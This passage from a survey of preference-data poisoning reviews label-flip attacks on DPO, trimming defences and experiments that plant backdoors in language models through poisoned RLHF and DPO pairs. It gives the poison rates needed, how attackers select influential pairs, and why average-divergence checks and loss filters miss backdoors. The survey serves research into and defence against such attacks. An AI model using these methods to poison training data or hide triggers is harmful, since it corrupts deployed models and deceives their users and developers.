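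*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) later tested a harder target, the mirror image of the cleanly trained policy, which is as far from the reference but in the opposite direction. On 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, BMP-A left about 70% of the required gradient uncancelled with 5% of the labels, about half with 10%, about a quarter with 20%, and between 10% and 17% with 30%. Reversing a policy on all prompts at once therefore takes a large share of the labels, at least with this algorithm.

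### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

That paper is mainly about defence. Because a flip changes the gradient by βv, its largest possible effect is that vector's length, s = β‖v‖. A flip reverses the sign of v without changing its length, so the defender can calculate every score s correctly from poisoned data.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest, where K is the defender's upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but gives the pair ranked r among the top K the weight

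exp( −(K + 1 − r)/τ )

In the main experiment, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair keeps 9% of its weight and pairs near the cut-off keep almost all of theirs.

Neither method tries to identify false labels. Unlike the trimmed likelihood of Mandal and colleagues, both ignore how well each label fits. However, the highest-scoring pairs, which Trim-K removes, are those whose responses differ most in their features, and they are also the most informative about which features people prefer.

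Yang and colleagues split the error in the gradient into two parts. The first is the bias that trimming causes even on honest labels, and the second is the effect of flipped pairs that survive it. With N pairs, let δ be the highest score among the remaining pairs and S the sum of the K removed scores. Then

bias on honest labels ≤ (Kδ + S)/N

surviving attack effect ≤ Kδ/(N − K)

The bounds hold for every choice of K labels, even one made by an attacker who knows the defence. But they do not show that trimming helps. Because each flip has a fixed effect in ordinary DPO, K flips change the average gradient by at most S/N, and the two bounds for Trim-K always add up to more than that. Trimming can do better than ordinary DPO only if its actual bias on honest labels is much smaller than the bound.

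The example shows how trimming can make an attack more damaging. All 100 comparisons have the same score, so the defender has to break the tie. Suppose K is 30 and the removed pairs are a typical mix of 24 wins for A and 6 for B. An attacker who knows which pairs will remain flips 30 of the 56 remaining wins for A, which leaves A with 26 wins and B with 44. The 30 flips therefore reverse the preference under Trim-K, whereas they only erased it under ordinary DPO.

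If training keeps the parameters within a bounded region, a gradient error of size E leads to a parameter error of at most E/m at every step, where m is again the curvature of the loss, and to a KL divergence from the clean policy of at most ½(E/m)². With β = 1 and 384 features, as in the main experiment, m cannot exceed about 0.0026 if training can change all the parameters. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 then requires E to be below about 0.001. With 30% of the labels flipped, the bound on the surviving attack effect alone is 0.43δ, so the guarantee is of little use unless the two responses in each remaining pair are nearly identical.

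Adding the quadratic penalty to the average loss raises the curvature from m to m + λ and increases the bias by at most λR, where R is the radius of the region.

### What trimming achieved in experiments

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or with BMP-A aimed at the mirror-image policy. About 35,000 pairs had a score of zero, probably because the text was cut off at 256 tokens and some prompts left no room for the response. The two targeted attacks therefore flipped about 38% of the labels that could matter.

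The table gives the average KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on honest labels, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better. In the first column, the defender correctly assumes there is no attack.

| | No attack | Random flips | Highest scores | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
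| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes, which is its best possible case. Against BMP-A, it does worse than no defence. Of the 48,000 pairs it removed, 20,232 had false labels and 27,768 had honest ones, and more than half of the false labels stayed in the data.

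The quadratic penalty provides most of the protection against BMP-A. It lowers the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without any trimming, and trimming lowers it by a further 0.012. Which pairs are trimmed matters, because removing random pairs instead gave a divergence 0.009 higher. On honest or randomly flipped data, removing random pairs worked better.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips is the best method in the table when the flips are random and the worst when BMP-A chooses them, as the example of 100 chosen flips in the previous section would suggest. WDPO, designed for shifts in the population whose preferences are recorded, has the lowest divergence under BMP-A. Its results barely change from column to column, so it resists false labels largely by depending less on labels in general. Without an attack, it is further from the clean policy than any other method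 in the table.

Results on smaller samples from three datasets follow the same pattern. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers are, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by AI models. BMP-A chose which preferences to flip, and each figure is an average over three runs on 6,000 pairs. The divergence here covers only two responses per prompt, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

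| | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

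With 5% of the labels flipped, none of these defences improves on ordinary DPO, because the penalty moves the policy further from the clean one than the attack does. With 30% flipped, the penalty removes 40% to 61% of the divergence, and trimming changes the result by at most 0.004.

### A wrongly guessed K

The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips. On data with no flips, assuming 48,000 led to a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K, so overestimating K did fairly little harm in the main experiment.

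Yang and colleagues also fixed the attack at 20% of the labels and varied K, the share the defender assumes was attacked, from 0% to 32%. Raising K generally made Trim-K worse without the penalty. On HH-RLHF, for example, its divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110 across that range. K had little effect once the penalty was added, and on Stanford Human Preferences the divergence fell slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036.

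They then picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out prompts. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were at or above the true 20%, so the guarantee usually didn't cover the best choice in practice. For Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K without the penalty, the selected K was zero (no trimming) in 16 of 18 cases. A real defender could not select K this way, because it requires a policy trained on honest labels.

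### Where the log-linear theory stops

For a neural network, a flip changes the gradient by

β ( ∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y′|x) )

where y is the response that the honest label prefers. This depends on θ, so it changes during training. The attacker can still calculate the vectors at the target parameter and look for flips that cancel the gradient there. But the loss may have many points with zero gradient, and training may never reach the one the attacker has in mind. The trimming scores have the same problem, since a pair that looks harmless at the start can become influential later.

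In RLHF, flipping a preference label changes the reward model's gradient by a fixed amount if the reward is linear in the features. But the policy is trained in a second stage, and the theory does not cover how the error carries over to it.

The flip attacks also assume that the attacker knows the features exactly, which is realistic only for a public model. In the main experiments of both papers, the policy is a linear layer on frozen embeddings from a small text encoder. The defence paper adds preliminary tests with a network of eight hidden units. The researchers measured distances between policies over fixed candidate responses, so the figures do not show how the attacks would change a language model's text.

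## Experiments with poisoned preference data in language models

The theory in the previous section covers policies that are linear in fixed features. Since 2023, researchers have poisoned the preference data of real language models, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the pairs. How much poison an attack needs depends largely on whether the honest labels contradict it. Honest labels almost never contradict attacks that act only on rare prompts, and ordinary tests seldom reveal these attacks.

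### Changing answers to ordinary prompts

One early attack aimed to make answers longer, which raises the cost of running a model. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a dataset that records which of two answers is less harmful and flipped 5% of its labels, always in favour of the longer answer. They trained a reward model on the result and used it to train LLaMA-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In one version they chose at random among the suitable pairs, and in the other they selected pairs to increase length with little loss of safety.

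| | Honest labels | Random choice | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The selected flips made answers 36% longer, although they changed the reward model only moderately. The clean reward model scored the longer of two test answers higher 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the poisoned one. The poisoned model was only one percentage point less accurate at telling safe answers from harmful ones, so a routine test of the reward model would probably have missed the attack.

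Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, injected new preference pairs instead of flipping labels. They wanted to make FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, mention a particular company or group, either favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 from HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also put some of the injected answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model learns from before any reward is involved.

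The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. It counted as a success if the share of test prompts that produced the mention the attacker wanted rose and reached at least 10%. Favourable mentions were easier to produce than unfavourable ones. On HH-RLHF, all six targets received favourable mentions on at least 95% of test prompts, even where the mention was irrelevant. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change, but anyone who read a few of the final model's answers would have noticed the attack.

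This experiment used best-of-N training. In each of three rounds, the model produced 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and the model then trained on the chosen answers. Selection is limited to answers the model already produces, so it can make an answer at most 32 times as likely. An attacker can still do a lot within this limit. If the mention an attacker wants appears in 5.3% of answers to every prompt, about 82% of prompts will have at least one among their 32 samples. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model started out making the mention in more than 5.3% of answers.

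Making a model generally harmful takes far more poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, flipped harmlessness labels and trained Mistral 7B with DPO. Without a special signal in the prompt, they needed to flip about 25% of the labels, even when they chose influential pairs. Flipping these labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

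The difference probably arises because the labels in a harmlessness dataset contradict this goal. Few of them concern the length of an answer or the merits of a company, so an attacker who targets either has fewer honest labels to outweigh.

Two newer studies also measure effects without a signal. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the quality of a language model trained with DPO fell gradually as more labels were flipped. A reward model compared the language model's answers to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with those of a model trained on clean labels. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean equal quality.

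*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines whether users can insert false information into a language model through their feedback. After DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about 11% more often than before. The false information appeared in about 5% of its open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, did not change significantly. Such an attack can go unnoticed without a secret trigger, because a general test is unlikely to ask about the false claim.

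### Backdoors in the reward model and the policy

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a backdoor that switches off a model's safety training whenever a chosen signal appears in the prompt. They poisoned a harmlessness dataset of about 42,500 pairs and used PPO to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

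| Poisoned pairs | None | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the signal | 73.1% | 74.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy with the signal | 73.3% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned preference pairs were enough to corrupt the reward model, but the language model trained against it stayed safe until the poisoned share reached about 5%, or some 2,100 pairs. The larger model became vulnerable at the same share. On prompts without the signal, the average reward did not change as the poisoned share increased.

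The second training stage therefore gave some protection. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't write the model's answers in that stage or label them directly. They also suggest that RLHF is robust to false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among human judges. The KL penalty may also have helped, since a reward model that scores harmful answers only slightly higher gives the policy little reward for moving far from the reference policy. Rando and Tramèr's experiments do not test that explanation.

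Narrower backdoors needed less poisoned data. When the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for the backdoor to work, although the effect spread little to other topics.

Some backdoors are harder to hide because they also change answers to questions they don't target. Wang and colleagues tried to lengthen answers to only one common type of question. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others. On the other questions, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

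### Backdoors under DPO

Under DPO, the false labels act on the policy directly. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of attacks, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF to make the model mention a company or a political subject when the signal was present. The average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

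Larger models were not consistently safer. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi family, the larger model was slightly more resistant.

These numbers also depend on the signal. With the same target and budget, changing the signal raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 5% to 97%, so a model that resisted the standard signal may be vulnerable to another. The backdoors also responded to new signals of the same kind as those in the training data. In one test of Llama-3-8B, the helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 with the trained signals and to between 28 and 32 with new ones.

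In a second set of attacks, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse in one respect. When the signal was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty fell by at most 12. In both sets of attacks, behaviour without the signal usually changed by less than 2 points. The largest exception was Llama-2-13B, where mentions of one company changed by 16 points.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker can poison far fewer pairs under DPO by choosing influential ones. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) on the same harmlessness dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. The table shows how much more harmful a clean reward model rated the answers when the signal was present.

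| | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random | 5%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

The paper concludes that poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs can have the same effect as poisoning 4% or 5%, if the attacker selects which pairs to poison. GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 support this, but the table supports a more modest claim, that poisoning 1% of the pairs by selection has about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random, or a larger one. The attacker must also know the model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of theirs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

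In the earlier PPO experiments, poisoning the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model about as much as poisoning random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two training stages make it less sensitive to selected pairs. With 10% random poisoning, they found PPO and DPO about equally vulnerable.

More recent work targets wider groups of prompts. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) use DPO to make a model give harmful answers to violent requests from angry users while behaving normally towards everyone else. No single phrase activates the backdoor. They report that it generalizes to expressions of anger absent from the training data better than earlier attacks do, and that it leaves ordinary performance intact.

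*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs were poisoned. The attack succeeded more often on new prompts, and the models kept their gains on the ordinary benchmark. But even where the models had learned to assign the false answer a higher probability than the honest one, they were less consistent in producing the kind of answer the attacker wanted. Measuring preferences between given answers can therefore overstate an attack's effect on generated text.

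### Why average distance misses a backdoor

In most backdoor experiments, the attacker supplies every training pair that contains the signal. The false pairs may be only 0.5% of the dataset, but local contamination on prompts with the signal is 100% because none of those prompts has an honest label.

The backdoor adds correspondingly little to the average distance from the reference policy. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to nearly 1 on prompts with the signal, the KL divergence on those prompts is about 13.8. If they make up 0.5% of all prompts and nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is only 0.07. Spread evenly over all prompts, the same divergence could raise the frequency of some trait from 50% to at most about 68%. If the designer measures the distance only on prompts without the signal, the backdoor doesn't change the measurement.

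This weakness affects a cap on the average distance more than it affects the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The objective averages both the penalty and the reward over prompts, so a prompt's rarity cancels out. However rare the prompt is, the reward model must favour the harmful answer by about 14β, as calculated earlier, to make up for its low starting probability. A higher β therefore still raises the reward gap that a backdoor needs. A designer who stops training when the average distance reaches a limit gets little protection, because the backdoor adds almost nothing to that average.

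### Stronger penalties and shorter training

Pathmanathan and colleagues directly tested the effect of the penalty's strength by varying β in DPO on Llama 2 7B with 4% and 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor was weaker at higher values of β. This agrees with the log-linear example without an extra penalty, where a smaller β also made the attack easier. The paper doesn't compare how much the model learned from honest labels at each β, so it doesn't show how much a higher β reduced that learning.

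Rando and Tramèr adjusted PPO's KL coefficient to keep the model from producing badly formed text, but they do not report how different values affected the backdoor. The best-of-N training that Baumgärtner and colleagues used has no KL coefficient.

Fu and colleagues compared training methods on Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF. Two of the methods are relevant to conservatism. SimPO has no reference policy, and IPO limits the target gap between two answers even when all the labels agree, a case in which DPO has no finite optimum. The comparison also includes SLiC-HF and rDPO, which is Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips. The scores are averages for helpfulness and harmlessness.

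| | DPO | IPO | rDPO | SimPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality with the signal | 30.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Change in quality without the signal | 6.5 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

IPO reduced the effect of the attack by about a quarter, but it also produced the largest change on prompts without the signal. SimPO was no more vulnerable than DPO, so DPO's reference policy gave no visible protection. However, the methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

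Longer training strengthened the attacks in all four studies that varied training length. Wang and colleagues found this for PPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues for DPO, and Baumgärtner and colleagues for most targets over successive best-of-N rounds. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a backdoor at a 3% poisoning rate failed after one epoch of PPO and worked after two. Stopping early should therefore help, but the model would also learn less from honest labels, and none of the four studies tested early stopping as a defence.

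Staying close to the reference policy can also preserve poison from an earlier training stage. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attacker poisoned the reasoning examples used for fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO for two epochs on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores also fell.

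The paper suggests that the new reasoning patterns conflicted with both the harmful and the useful patterns the model had learned. If the poisoned model was also the reference policy, as is usual, the penalty discouraged the model from moving away from the poisoned behaviour.

### Filtering false pairs

The simplest filters remove the examples with the highest training loss. Wang and colleagues removed the top 5% and trained again. The average answer fell from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, which undid about 40% of the attack's effect on length. But the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for the clean model, probably because the filter also removed some pairs that trained the model to avoid harm.

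High loss is an even poorer guide to backdoors. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the tenth of the dataset with the highest loss contained few of the false pairs, because a model that has learned a backdoor fits those pairs well. The tenth with the lowest loss contained about 60% of the false pairs when the attacker had selected them deliberately, but this filter worked poorly when the attacker had chosen pairs at random. Even in the favourable case, removing that tenth would leave false pairs making up 2.2% of the remaining data. In their tests on Mistral, poisoning 1% of the data with deliberately selected pairs was enough for a strong backdoor. Two other filters, which look for unusual internal representations or gradients, also missed most of the poisoned pairs.

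A milder approach is to give suspicious pairs less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* does this because, on a language model, at most half of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. At every flip rate tested, a judge preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Undoing the added flips could at best have matched that model, so the reweighting must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing the influence of mistakes already in the dataset. The flips in this experiment were not tied to any signal. On prompts where all the labels are false and agree with one another, a method that looks for inconsistent labels has little inconsistency to detect.

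Using separate data for the reward model looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues took answers from their poisoned language models and ranked them with a reward model trained without poisoned data. This reward model selected few answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the available answers contained one. They therefore recommend a trusted source for the reward data, or at least different sources for the reward data and the fine-tuning data. They did not train a language model with the clean reward model, so it is uncertain how much protection this would give. This approach also requires a second dataset.

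None of these studies tested an ensemble of reward models. If all the members learned from the same poisoned pairs, they would probably agree on the wrong answer. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's two reward models when the signal was present fell to 42.5% for the smaller model and 45.1% for the larger. An ensemble whose members train on data from different sources would be a better test.

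### Fraction or count

Collecting more honest data makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the dataset, but not if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. Which of these is true may differ between stages of training.

For pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, the evidence suggests that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr also cite an earlier attack on instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, that needed only about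 100 examples to produce a specific behaviour.

Rando and Tramèr judge that the fraction of preference data that is poisoned matters more than the count. Two epochs at a 3% rate exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one epoch at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. The comparison is flawed because the reward models also differed. When the signal was present, the one trained with 3% poison scored the safer answer higher 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one trained with 5%. The second epoch also repeated the same prompts.

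The results of Baumgärtner and colleagues are weak evidence for the opposite. Their first dataset contained 3,500 false pairs (1% of the total) and their second contained 2,000 (4.6%). The poisoned reward models scored the attacker's answer above the originally preferred one about equally often, 90% of the time on the first dataset and 88% on the second. But the clean reward models already did so 65% and 22% of the time, so the attacker had less to change on the first, larger dataset.

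Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with that share. Their fitted line for one model, Phi-2, is evidence against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. It gives a frequency of 0.07% without poison, 0.12% when 0.5% of the data is poisoned and 1.2% at 3%. For another model and target, the line exceeds 100% at 3%, so it cannot hold over the whole range. Because the dataset's size stayed the same, the number of poisoned examples rose with their share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of number and share.

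In theory, the number of false pairs an attacker needs could grow with the dataset or stay the same. It grows when honest pairs compare the same answers as the false ones, because the attacker has to outweigh them, as in the injection example based on Nika and colleagues' work. Prompts with a secret signal have no honest pairs, so adding ordinary data does not reduce the share of false pairs among them. A larger dataset could still weaken a backdoor under PPO, because the signal would appear in a smaller share of the policy's training prompts. To settle the question for preference data, researchers would have to put the same number of false pairs into datasets of different sizes, which none of these preference studies did.
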